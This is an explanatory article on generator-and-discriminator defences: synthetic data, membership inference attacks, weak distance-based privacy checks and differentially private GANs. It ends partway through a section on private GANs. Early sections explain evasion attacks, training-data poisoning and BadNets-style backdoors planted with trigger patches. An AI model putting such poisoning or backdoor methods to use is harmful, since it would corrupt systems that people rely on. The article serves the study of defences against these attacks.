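# Generator-and-discriminator defences for machine learning: synthetic training data and the screening of unusual or poisoned inputs

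## What are generator-and-discriminator defences meant to do?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes using examples. One network, the generator, turns random noise into artificial data resembling the examples. The other, the discriminator, scores whether an item is a real example or came from the generator. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police, each forcing the other to improve.

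Generator-and-discriminator models were originally meant to produce realistic samples. Researchers in security and privacy have since used each half separately. A generator can supply synthetic data to replace or supplement sensitive records. A discriminator can screen inputs, so that those scored as unlike the training data go to a human reviewer or are discarded. Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021), in *Generative Models for Security*, survey such work, including intrusion detection, malware detection and privacy-preserving data synthesis.

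### Leakage, evasion and poisoning

These defences are meant to counter three kinds of attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides common terms for all three.

The first threat is leakage of training records. The simplest form is membership inference, in which an attacker uses a model or its output to infer whether a given record was in the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model only on its HIV patients and lets outsiders query it. Someone who already has a neighbour's blood results, and can tell from the model's answers that those results were in the training data, now knows that the neighbour has HIV. Other attacks recover the content of the records. Vassilev and colleagues point out that encrypting the data during training doesn't prevent any of these attacks, because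 the attacker extracts the information from the finished model.

An evasion attack alters an input at the time of use so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In one well-known demonstration, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and an image classifier misclassified the signs, though a person would still recognise them. The attacker usually computes, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would push the model towards the wrong answer, changes every pixel slightly in that direction, and repeats while keeping the total change under a limit. Real-world attackers often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping,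 masking or blurring images.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Some poisoning makes a model worse overall. An early attack on spam filters used spam filled with words from legitimate mail, and after training on it the filter blocked more legitimate messages. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In BadNets, the first such attack (2017), the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The resulting classifier assigned any image with the patch to that class. A backdoor attacker must therefore alter both the training data, to plant the backdoor, and the later input, to add the trigger.

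A human who looked through the BadNets images would notice wrong labels, but in clean-label poisoning every poisoned example has a label that looks correct to a human checker. This setting is realistic. For example, anyone can submit a file to the platforms that collect malware samples, and antivirus software then assigns the label, so the attacker controls only the file. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples to work.

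The danger an attacker poses depends partly on what he knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and settings. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the answers. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might know the architecture but not the weights. Even so, recent black-box methods typically evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. A black-box attacker can also train a substitute model, build white-box attacks on it and use them against the target. Researchers still test against white-box attackers to measure the worst case. For a defence, the most important test of this kind is the adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

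### The GAN game

The two networks of a GAN play a game over a single formula:

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real example, z is a string of random numbers, and G(z) is the artificial example that the generator makes from z. D gives the probability that its input is real, and E stands for an average over many draws. The left-hand term is highest when D gives real examples a probability of 1, and the right-hand term is highest when D gives generated examples a probability of 0. Training tunes the discriminator to increase the formula's value and the generator to decrease it. The generator can affect only the right-hand term, because G does not appear in the left-hand one.

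Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. The computer draws a batch of real examples and a batch of noise, runs the noise through the generator, and shifts the discriminator's weights a little in the direction that raises the formula's value. Then it draws fresh noise and shifts the generator's weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Goodfellow and colleagues took one discriminator step for each generator step, the option that needs the least computing. Perfecting the discriminator every time would take too much computing, and on a finite dataset the discriminator would fit the quirks of the particular examples.

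Early in training, the generator's samples are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The term log(1 − D(G(z))) is then almost flat, so the generator has little slope to follow. To avoid this, the generator can be trained to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. For a sample that the discriminator rates as 1% likely to be real, the slope of this replacement is about a hundred times steeper, and the training process still has the same fixed point.

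At that resting point, the generator's distribution matches that of the real data. The discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every input, because the best possible discriminator compares how densely real and generated examples fall at a given point, and the two densities are now equal. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real networks satisfy neither condition, and Goodfellow and colleagues admitted that the guarantee does not hold in practice.

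Bauer and Bindschaedler explain that if one network gets far ahead of the other, the training signal shrinks until improvement stops. Even a balanced pair can suffer mode collapse, where the generator repeatedly produces a few high-scoring samples and ignores the rest of the data's variety. This is a nuisance in a picture generator, but in synthetic hospital records it could mean that rare diseases disappear.

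The conditional GAN is one of two variants that appear often in the defensive literature. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, fed a label to both networks along with their usual inputs, so that a user can ask for a sample of a particular class. Generating synthetic data to train a classifier requires something like this, since the samples need labels. Mirza and Osindero demonstrated the method on handwritten digits and presented the results as a proof of concept; on a rough likelihood estimate, their model did worse than an ordinary GAN (132 against 225).

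The other variant, the Wasserstein GAN, changes how training measures the gap between real and generated data. With an optimal discriminator, the original formula amounts to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't guide training when the two distributions don't overlap. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, give the example of two parallel lines, one for the real data and one for the generated data. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 however far apart the lines are and zero only when they coincide, so it gives no indication of which way to move the generated line. They replace it with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to move the probability in one distribution to match the other. For the parallel lines, this is the distance between them.

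To estimate that distance, training replaces the discriminator with a critic, which can output any number. Training widens the gap between the critic's average scores on real and generated examples, while limiting how steeply the score can change between nearby inputs. *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (2017) explains that it is called a critic because it scores its inputs rather than classifying them. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the critic five updates for each generator update and enforced the steepness limit by clamping every weight between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Most later work instead adds a penalty on the critic's slope to the training formula, an approach that *Using Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for the Design of Monte Carlo Simulations* (2019) describes. Adding a constant to all of a critic's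 scores leaves the gap unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero, and anyone who uses them to flag inputs must set the cut-off from data.

### Models that give a likelihood

A GAN can produce samples, but it does not directly measure how probable a given input is. Other generative models provide a likelihood, which is the probability density the model assigns to an input, usually stated as a logarithm. The likelihood is an obvious candidate for a familiarity score, and much of the screening literature relies on it.

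Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, divides generative models along this line. Two families give the likelihood exactly. An autoregressive model splits an input into a sequence and multiplies the probability of each piece given all the pieces before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Language models that predict the next fragment of text belong to this family. Sampling is slow because the model generates the pieces one at a time. WaveNet, a 2016 speech model, needed two minutes of computing to produce one second of audio. A normalizing flow instead turns noise into data through a reversible transformation, so the likelihood of an input is the density of the noise it came from, multiplied by a factor for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes space at that point.

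Variational autoencoders and diffusion models do not give an exact likelihood. A variational autoencoder compresses each input into a short code and rebuilds the input from it. Computing the exact likelihood would mean summing over every possible code, which is infeasible, so training uses a lower bound. A diffusion model adds noise to examples step by step and trains a network to remove it. It also gives a bound, or a numerical estimate that takes some extra computation.

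Goodfellow and colleagues had to estimate the density of test images under their GAN by placing a small bell curve around each generated sample and combining the curves. They conceded that this estimate has high variance and performs poorly on high-dimensional data. In effect, someone who wants to screen inputs with a GAN has to use the discriminator's score or build a workaround.

GAN-like models held the state of the art in image generation "for a long time", according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), but diffusion models have largely displaced them. The two defensive roles remain. A diffusion model or a language model can also produce substitute records, and its likelihood, or something close to it, can be used to screen inputs.

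### What each defence assumes

Synthetic data depends on the assumption that samples keep the statistics of the training records without reproducing the individuals. A hospital that releases generated records hopes that researchers will find the same link between age and blood pressure as in the real ones, and that no record will belong to a real person. The GAN formula addresses only the first hope, because it rewards resemblance to the data and doesn't penalise a generator for copying a real record. The generator never receives real records as input, but the discriminator does, and the discriminator's gradients steer the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues printed the nearest training image beside some of their samples to show that the network had not memorised the training set. This is a reasonable check on a few pictures, but it doesn't guarantee privacy. Differential privacy provides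 a formal guarantee by limiting how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of any output.

Screening assumes that attacks look unlike normal data. Vassilev and colleagues write that methods for cleaning a training set before use rely on poisoned samples typically differing from regular ones. This seems right for clumsy attacks, but more careful ones are designed to look normal. Evasion attackers often keep the alteration too small for a person to notice, and clean-label poison is meant to pass inspection. A model might still pick up statistical traces that people miss, so the assumption could still hold, but it needs testing against each kind of attack.

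The screen can also make the opposite mistake and flag harmless inputs, because at best it detects whether an input is unfamiliar, not whether it is hostile. Many harmless inputs look nothing like the training data. If the hospital buys a new scanner, for example, its images may be out-of-distribution inputs, meaning that they come from a different distribution than the training data. In that case, a screen that detects novelty perfectly will flag them all.

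### How to score a detector

A detector gives each input a suspicion score, and its operator sets a threshold above which an input raises an alarm. The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that do. Lowering the threshold can only increase both rates, so either one means little without the other.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless input. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

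None of these numbers depends on how common attacks are, and the value of an alarm depends on that very heavily. Take a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and suppose that one input in 1,000 is an attack. A million inputs then break down as follows:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless inputs | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |

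Of the 50,900 alarms, 950 are real, or about one in 54. If only that one point on the detector's curve is known, joining it to the corners with straight lines gives an AUROC of 0.95, which would look excellent in a results table. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1%. Vassilev and colleagues list the need for very low rates of both false alarms and missed detections among the difficulties of anomaly detection in cybersecurity.

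The harm from a false alarm depends on the job. In payment screening, each one blocks a paying customer, and 49,950 of them would probably lead the operator to switch off the detector within a week. In cleaning a training set, each one removes a harmless example, and a large dataset can often lose 5% of its contents without much harm. But a screen for unusual data removes the most unusual 5% rather than a random 5%, and that may include the only examples of a rare disease or a minority dialect that the model would have seen.

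## Is data from a generator safe to use in place of sensitive records?

To replace private records with generated ones, a data holder such as a hospital fits a generator to its table of patient records. It then samples a new table, usually with as many rows as the original, and either publishes it or trains a model on it. The holder keeps the original table private and should do the same with the generator, because attacks that use the generator work better than attacks that use only its output.

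The generator does not have to be a GAN. IndHist, the simplest one in the experiments below, counts how often each value appears in each column and samples every column separately. BayNet learns which columns depend on which others and samples each value based on the values it depends on. CTGAN is a GAN adapted to tables that mix numbers and categories.

Some data holders replace only part of each row. *Synthetic data*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, gives the example of an emergency-department dataset with artificial locations and admission times but real causes of admission. Each row still belongs to a real patient. The stronger privacy claims are about fully synthetic data, where every value comes from the generator.

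### Measuring usefulness

The usual test is whether a model trained on generated records works on real ones. *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs* (2017) calls this "train on synthetic, test on real". The data holder sets aside some real records, trains the generator on the rest, and samples labelled records from it. The data holder then trains a classifier on those samples, measures its accuracy on the real records set aside, and compares the result with that of a classifier trained on real records.

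Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, ran this test on hospital records from Texas. They trained a classifier on 1,000 records from 2013 to sort patients into five levels of mortality risk, then tested it on records from 2014. It was right 72.2% of the time when trained on the real records, 68.0% when trained on BayNet's synthetic version, and 70.5% when trained on a conventionally anonymised version. The anonymisation followed an NHS England procedure that coarsens categories, drops rows with rare values and caps extreme numbers. With 5,000 records, accuracy rose to 74.2% for the real data but only to 68.9% for BayNet's, so more data did not close the gap.

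A loss of four points might be acceptable, but accuracy on one task is a poor guide to how well the rest of the table matches the real data. In the same study, the average accommodation charge was between 9,000 and 11,000 in the real samples and between 218,000 and 232,000 in BayNet's synthetic ones. Most of this error came from the column's range, which the generator needs in advance. Stadler and colleagues estimated the range from a different year's patients to avoid revealing the extremes in the private records. When they used the private records' range instead, the error in the average fell from 215,000 to 9,000.

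A good score on this test is also no evidence of privacy, because a generator that copied its training set row for row would score as well as the real data.

### How new rows can reveal old ones

The crudest leak is memorisation, where the generator reproduces a training record exactly or nearly so. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) warns that deleting every synthetic row that matches a real one also leaks information. Even a random generator will eventually produce every possible record, so if a particular record never appears in a large enough sample, its absence reveals that it was in the training data.

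A synthetic table can also leak private information without containing a copy of anyone's record. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) found a clear case in Adult, a widely used extract of 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. Only one person in it has the Netherlands as their native country. When CTGAN's training data included that person's record, 92% of the synthetic datasets contained a row with that country, compared with none when the record was left out. Such a row reveals that the person's record was in the training data, even if the age, job and income in the row don't match theirs.

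Synthetic data should be judged by whether the output would have looked different without a given person's record, not by whether it contains any real rows. For someone with a typical record, the difference is usually too small to detect, because the generator would have learned the same patterns from hundreds of similar people. But an unusual person may be the only reason that a value, or a combination of values, appears in the output at all.

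### Membership inference against generators

In *LOGAN*, Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017) ran the first membership inference attacks on generative models. They trained image generators on a random tenth of a dataset, then gave the attacker the whole dataset and the size of the training set. The attacker had to pick out the training images.

In the white-box version, the attacker has a copy of the GAN's discriminator, uses it to score every image, and picks the n highest-scoring images, where n is the number of training images. If the discriminator has overfitted, meaning that it has learned details specific to its training images, it gives those images higher scores than equally real images outside the training set.

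In the black-box version, the attacker sees only generated samples. He trains his own GAN on them and then uses its discriminator in the same way. The table below gives the share of training images that each attack identified, where guessing would find 10%. DCGAN is an early GAN for images, DCGAN+VAE combines it with a variational autoencoder, and BEGAN is a variant whose discriminator is trained to rebuild each image.

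| Generator and images | Attacker has the discriminator | Attacker has only samples |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 100% | 40% |
| DCGAN+VAE, faces | 100% | 38% |
| BEGAN, faces | 62% | not tried |
| DCGAN, objects | 100% | 37% |
| DCGAN+VAE, objects | 80% | 20% |
| BEGAN, objects | 19% | not tried |

The training sets were small (1,323 faces and 6,000 objects), and the generators passed over them hundreds of times, which encourages overfitting. But Hayes and colleagues point out that DCGAN's creators had trained it for about twice as many updates relative to the size of the dataset, so these training conditions weren't artificial. BEGAN made good images and leaked much less, so greater realism doesn't necessarily mean more leakage.

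*GAN-Leaks* (2019) attributes the discriminator's leakage to its being trained to score training records highly, and presents a simpler attack that needs no second GAN. The attacker finds the generated sample closest to the target record, then corrects for how easy that record would be to imitate even if it weren't in the training data. Using only generated samples, this attack matched LOGAN on celebrity faces and beat it on two non-image datasets. Attackers did better when they could also choose the generator's input noise or read its weights.

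Hayes and colleagues had also tried a distance attack, which averaged each real image's distance to many generated ones, but it did no better than guessing. Averaging probably hides the evidence of memorisation, because a generator that has memorised one face still produces thousands of others. *Reconstruction and Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models* (2019) likewise obtained a working attack by considering only the generated samples near the record in question.

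Hospitals and statistics offices mostly share tables rather than images of faces. Stadler and colleagues attacked synthetic tables under realistic limits. Their attacker sees a single published table and cannot query the generator, but she knows the target's full record and the kind of generator, and has 10,000 reference records from the same population. She uses these records to train practice generators, called shadow models, on samples that either include or omit the target. She then trains a classifier to tell whether a synthetic table came from a generator trained with the target's record, using summary features such as averages, value counts or correlations, and applies it to the published table.

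They reported the outcome as a privacy gain:

privacy gain = 1 − (P[guesses "in" when the target is in] − P[guesses "in" when the target is out])

A gain of 1 means the attacker does no better than chance, and 0 means the target is as exposed as if the hospital had published the real table. If the target is equally likely to be in or out of that table, the attacker guesses correctly 60% of the time at a gain of 0.8 and 85% of the time at a gain of 0.3.

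The five randomly chosen people had gains close to 1. The five outliers, whom the researchers picked for rare categories or extreme values, had much lower gains. In the Texas data, four of them had average gains below 0.8 with all three generators under one version of the attack. With CTGAN, three were below 0.3, and one was below 0.005, which is almost no protection. Ten people are too few to estimate how common such exposure is, but these results show that synthetic data does not inherently protect everyone.

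The researchers also could not tell in advance who would be exposed. IndHist samples each column separately, which should destroy the correlations between columns. Yet on the Adult data, an attack based on correlations lowered IndHist's worst gain from 0.64 to below 0.32 and changed which person was most exposed. Using the private records' own ranges fixed the problem with the accommodation charges, but it left three of the five outliers with a gain of at most 0.35, even in generators trained with differential privacy.

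### The distance check

Attacks like these take a lot of computing. Yao and colleagues used 1,000 shadow models for each target record in their main experiment. Many companies and researchers therefore use a cheaper check called distance to closest record (DCR). For each synthetic row s, it finds the nearest row r in the training data:

DCR(s) = min over r of distance(s, r)

The distance is typically a sum over the columns, using numerical differences for numbers and a count of mismatches for categories. The data holder also measures how far the holdout set, a group of real records that the generator never saw, lies from the training data. In the common version of the test, the synthetic table passes if the 5th percentile of its distances is at least as large as the holdout set's. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment* instead uses the share of synthetic rows that lie closer to a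 training record than to a holdout record, which should be about 50%. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) describes a version that divides the number of suspiciously close synthetic rows by the number expected among real records.

These checks would all catch a generator that copies wholesale, but Yao and colleagues showed that they miss much other leakage. They ran IndHist, BayNet and CTGAN on three datasets and attacked 100 outlier records in each of the nine combinations. They made the check stricter by requiring each synthetic dataset to pass two related tests, one of which counts exact matches. In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic dataset passed. Most combinations still leaked, with the attack reaching an AUROC of at least 0.6 for a sizeable share of the outliers and 0.8 or more for some. Where a noticeable number of datasets failed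 (12%, for BayNet on UK census data), the attack worked just as well on the ones that passed.

Outliers are the easiest targets, so the researchers also attacked all 1,000 training records for one pairing of generator and dataset, BayNet on Adult. The attack reached an AUROC of at least 0.6 for 200 records and at least 0.8 for 54, even though every synthetic dataset had passed. Moving the percentile anywhere between 0 and 10 didn't help.

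The check also missed privacy leaks from newer generators. Yao and colleagues trained twenty diffusion models for tables, ten each of two designs, and all twenty outputs passed. Yet at a threshold strict enough to wrongly flag none of the 200 records outside the training data, an attacker with the model's weights identified over 20% of the training records for more than half of the models of each design. An attacker with only the output identified over 5% in most cases. The average distance did not rank the models by privacy risk even roughly. Its correlation with the attack's success ranged from −0.03 to 0.47, whereas a useful privacy measure would have a clearly negative correlation.

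The Dutch record shows why. It had an AUROC of 0.94, the highest in the experiments with the three older generators, yet every dataset in that combination passed. Country is one of 15 columns, so it barely affects the distance. The synthetic rows with the revealing value weren't the closest to the real person. A percentile over the whole table is also unlikely to reflect what happens to one record in a thousand.

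Distance between synthetic and real records is the wrong measure of privacy. Suppose a program copies every patient's row and adds 200 to the age. The new rows would be far from the originals and could pass a distance check, yet anyone who subtracted 200 would recover the whole table. Failing a distance check is a good reason not to release a dataset, but passing is only weak evidence that the data is safe. Publishing the results of the check can also weaken privacy. According to Yao and colleagues, *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023) showed that an attacker who can repeatedly query both the generator and its distance scores can reconstruct entire training records.

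### Losing the rare cases

Rare records are the most likely to leak and also the most likely to be missing from the synthetic data. If mode collapse removes a rare disease from the synthetic table, the patients who have it are safe from exposure, but nobody can use the table to study the disease. CTGAN counters this by sampling rare categories more often during training, which makes the table more useful but also gives the network more chances to learn from the records of the few people in those categories.

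Training a classifier on synthetic data and testing it on real records will detect a severe collapse, because the classifier can't learn about cases it never sees. The reverse test, which trains on real data and tests on synthetic, will miss the collapse, because the classifier will do well if the generator produces only easy cases. But even the first test can miss the loss of one small group. If a disease affects one patient in 1,000, a classifier that gets all of those patients wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A data holder who cares about rare groups has to report accuracy for each one separately.

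The losses accumulate when each new generator learns from the previous one's output, a process called model collapse. Suppose one person in a table of 1,000 records has a certain condition, and a perfect generator gives that condition a probability of exactly 1 in 1,000. The chance that a fresh sample of 1,000 rows contains no such case is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Once the condition is missing from the training data, a generator that only reproduces what it has seen can't bring it back. After five rounds, the chance of loss is about 73%, and after ten it is about 84%. Real generators also add their own errors. Keeping the original records in the training set at every round prevents the permanent loss, but people who receive only the synthetic table can't do this.

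### The case for using it anyway

Synthetic data doesn't need to be perfect for many uses. *Confidentiality and linked data* (2019) describes researchers who write and debug their code on a synthetic file before working on the sensitive data in a restricted environment. An average twenty times too high does little harm there, because the final numbers come from the real records. According to the same work, the risks from the synthetic files released by then "seem relatively small".

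Some of the attack results support that judgement. Randomly chosen people in Stadler and colleagues' tables were almost perfectly protected, and *Reconstruction and Membership Inference Attacks* recommended GANs because they leaked less than variational autoencoders. The attackers also start with someone's complete record and thousands of similar ones, and may learn only that the person was in the table. That matters little for a general census extract, but a great deal for a table of HIV patients. Yao and colleagues defend such demanding tests by arguing that membership inference gives an upper limit for worse attacks, such as reconstructing a record, so a dataset that resists a strong membership attack should resist those too.

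The realistic alternative to synthetic data is often conventional anonymisation, which also has serious leaks. In the Texas data, anonymisation protected two of the five outliers well, because it tends to delete or cap unusual records, but it left the other three with privacy gains of at most 0.3 under at least one attack. Against the attack that used simple summary statistics, BayNet raised those three gains to at least 0.48, while another outlier's gain fell from 1.0 to 0.62. BayNet was also much better at hiding the length of a patient's hospital stay from an attacker who knew the rest of the record. Stadler and colleagues concluded that synthetic data offers no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than conventional anonymisation. Their figures fit that conclusion, but they also show that synthetic data spread protection more evenly and better protected the people whom anonymisation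 had left exposed.

The evidence supports using synthetic tables for software testing and exploratory work by people with controlled access. The case for posting a table publicly online is much weaker, particularly if it covers a sensitive condition and nobody has first tested it with privacy attacks.

### What data-protection authorities say

UK and EU data-protection rules do not apply to anonymous data, so a hospital gains a lot if its synthetic table qualifies as anonymous. However, neither the UK nor the EU authority treats data as anonymous just because it is labelled "synthetic".

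The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) judges synthetic data by whether someone can infer the original personal information from it. The ICO warns that some generation methods are vulnerable to membership inference, and suggests removing outliers or using differential privacy. It accepts weaker measures in a secure research environment than for a public release. It also concedes that some purposes allow no acceptable balance between privacy and usefulness, such as fraud detection, which depends on the outliers. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* sets the general standard that the risk of identification must be "sufficiently remote". That guidance has been under review since a new data law took effect in June 2025. *New ICO guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that the same information can be personal data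 for one organisation and anonymous for another that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

The newest EU document is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted as a draft on 7 July 2026. The text may still change, as consultation runs until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The draft names synthetic data and AI models as things people can query for new information about a particular individual. The data fails one of the draft's three tests for anonymity if the inference could affect that person and depends on their own record rather than on facts about the population at large. To check this, the EDPB suggests generating the data with and without the person's record and seeing whether the inference still works without it. Shadow-model attacks make essentially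 the same comparison.

Data that fails the test needs further analysis but does not automatically count as personal. The likelihood of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant for every individual in the dataset. A technique can count as successful even if it identifies only one person, provided the attacker can tell which person. Good average protection, such as Stadler and colleagues measured for random patients, would therefore not be enough if a recipient could realistically single out one outlier. The cost of an attack is also a weak defence, because the EDPB expects AI agents to make such techniques cheaper and cautions against assuming that nobody will be motivated to try.

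Even if the synthetic data is anonymous, the hospital needs a legal basis before it trains the generator, because producing anonymous data from patient records is itself processing of personal data.

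## How can a generator be trained with a privacy guarantee, and what does it cost?

A failed attack on a synthetic table is weak evidence that the table is safe, because the next attacker may have a better method. Differential privacy instead offers a proof that covers every possible attack, even by someone who already knows every other record in the training data. To get this guarantee, the data holder adds random noise while training the generator, which makes the synthetic data less useful. The size of this loss depends on the kind of data and on whether the generator can also learn from public data.

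### The definition

Let A be the whole procedure that turns a dataset into something published, such as a generator or a synthetic table. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ by one record, and let S be any set of possible outputs. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding a patient's record can raise the probability of any outcome she might fear to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. The same limit applies to removing her record, since D and D′ are interchangeable.

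Researchers call epsilon the privacy budget because each use of the data consumes some of it. Two private procedures run on the same data have a combined epsilon of at most the sum of their epsilons, and in a training run with thousands of noisy steps, every step adds to the total. Software called a privacy accountant tracks this total, using a tighter bound than simple addition gives. Anything computed from a private output without going back to the data adds nothing to epsilon. This property, called post-processing, lets the owner of a private generator draw a million rows without weakening the privacy guarantee.

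Delta is roughly the probability that the guarantee fails, and it has to be tiny. A program that picks one patient at random and publishes that patient's full record satisfies the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of 1/N, where N is the number of patients. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore set delta to 1/(N log N) in *DPImageBench*, a comparison of twelve private image generators. They point out that many earlier studies used 0.00001 regardless of dataset size. For the largest sensitive dataset in their benchmark, with 269,538 training images, 0.00001 is nearly three times 1/N.

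The definition protects one record, but a person may have several. If a patient has ten rows, one for each hospital visit, an epsilon of 1 per record may protect her only as well as an epsilon of 10 per person would. NIST, the US standards institute, treats the "unit of privacy", meaning whether a record or a person is protected, as part of the guarantee alongside epsilon in its guidelines on evaluating such guarantees (Special Publication 800-226, 2025).

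### What it means for an attacker

The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Let D include the target's record, let D′ omit it, and let S be all the outputs that lead the attacker to answer "in". The left-hand probability is then the attacker's detection rate and the right-hand one is the false-alarm rate:

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

The method of attack doesn't matter, because every attack amounts to some choice of S. For an attacker who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate, and with delta small enough to ignore, the limits are as follows:

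| Epsilon | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.99% |

At an epsilon of 10 the multiplier is about 22,000, so the inequality constrains only attackers whose false-alarm rate must stay below one in 22,000. On the privacy-gain scale that Stadler and colleagues used, where 1 is perfect protection and 0 is none, an epsilon of 1 guarantees everyone at least 0.54, while an epsilon of 10 guarantees about 0.0001.

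Published work still uses an epsilon of 10. Sana, Rahman and Rahman (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Customer Churn Prediction Model in the Context of Telecommunication Industry*, trained a private Wasserstein GAN on phone customers' records with that value. They concluded that models trained on its output are protected from membership inference. An epsilon of 10 doesn't establish this, though the output may well resist real attacks.

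A generator with an epsilon of 10 could be much safer than that number suggests. Epsilon limits the worst case, and the usual accounting assumes an attacker who sees every noisy training step, while the recipient of a synthetic table sees only the finished table. This is a reasonable defence of large epsilons, but anyone who makes it is again relying on failed attacks as evidence of privacy. Gong and colleagues point out that someone who only wants empirical privacy doesn't need differential privacy.

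The same inequality limits the influence of a record that an attacker has planted, which makes differential privacy a possible defence against poisoning too.

### Three places to put the noise

In a GAN, only the discriminator takes the real records as input. If no private information passes from the discriminator to the generator, the generator is safe to publish.

DPGAN, which Xie, Lin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Network*, makes the discriminator itself private. In the version that later researchers settled on, each discriminator step runs like this:

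1. Draw a random batch of real records and a batch of generated ones.
2. For each record separately, compute the gradient, meaning the change to the weights that this record calls for.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a limit C down to length C.
4. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise in proportion to C to every coordinate, and average.
5. Update the discriminator with the result, and charge the step to the privacy budget.

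Clipping limits how much one record can change the discriminator's weights, and the noise hides a change of that size. The 2018 version instead clamped the critic's weights, as the Wasserstein GAN does, and derived the limit on the gradients from that. The generator then trains against the discriminator as usual and has the same privacy guarantee by post-processing. The data holder may release the generator, its samples and even the discriminator. Releasing a discriminator trained without such noise is risky, since Hayes and colleagues used one to identify training images.

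*DP-CGAN* (Torkzadehmahani, Kairouz and Paten, 2020) used a conditional version, which generates labels along with the images. It clipped the gradients from real and generated examples separately to better control the influence of the real ones. On handwritten digits, with a single-digit epsilon, classifiers trained on the output reached an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.922 for classifiers trained on the real images.

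In PATE-GAN (2019), the data holder splits the records into separate groups and trains one discriminator, called a teacher, on each. Every teacher votes "real" or "fake" on each sample the generator produces, and the holder adds noise to the vote counts. Another discriminator, the student, learns from the generated samples and the noisy vote results, and the generator trains against the student. Since each record belongs to only one teacher's group, it can change at most one vote per sample. The holder may release the generator and the student but must keep the teachers private, because they are trained without any protection.

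A weakness of this design is that the student is never trained on real records, so it can't learn what realistic data looks like until the generator produces some. *Scalable Differentially Private Generative Student Model via PATE* (Long, Lin and colleagues, 2019) removes the student. In its method, G-PATE, each teacher computes how a generated record should change to score as more realistic. The data holder uses a random projection to reduce these changes to fewer dimensions and divides each dimension into bins, and the teachers vote for a bin. Noise is added to the vote counts, and the top bin is chosen only if enough teachers agree. The generator is then trained to produce the adjusted record. Only the generator and its samples may be released, but data holders usually don't need to publish anything else.

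On a credit-card fraud dataset, Long and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.907 for G-PATE, 0.887 for PATE-GAN and 0.874 for DPGAN. An ordinary GAN with no privacy guarantee scored 0.903. Adding privacy is unlikely to improve the data, so gaps of this size are probably due as much to training details as to the privacy method.

### Why the noise upsets the game

For several years researchers treated DPGAN as the baseline to beat. In *Private GANs, Revisited*, Bie, Kamath and Zhang (2023) argued that researchers had been training it badly. A GAN's two networks need to be roughly equal in strength, but DPGAN adds noise only to the discriminator's training. In their ordinary GAN, the discriminator distinguished real digits from generated ones with about 60% accuracy. When they added noise and changed nothing else, its accuracy dropped to 50% at the start of training and never recovered,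 so the generator was learning from a discriminator that did no better than chance.

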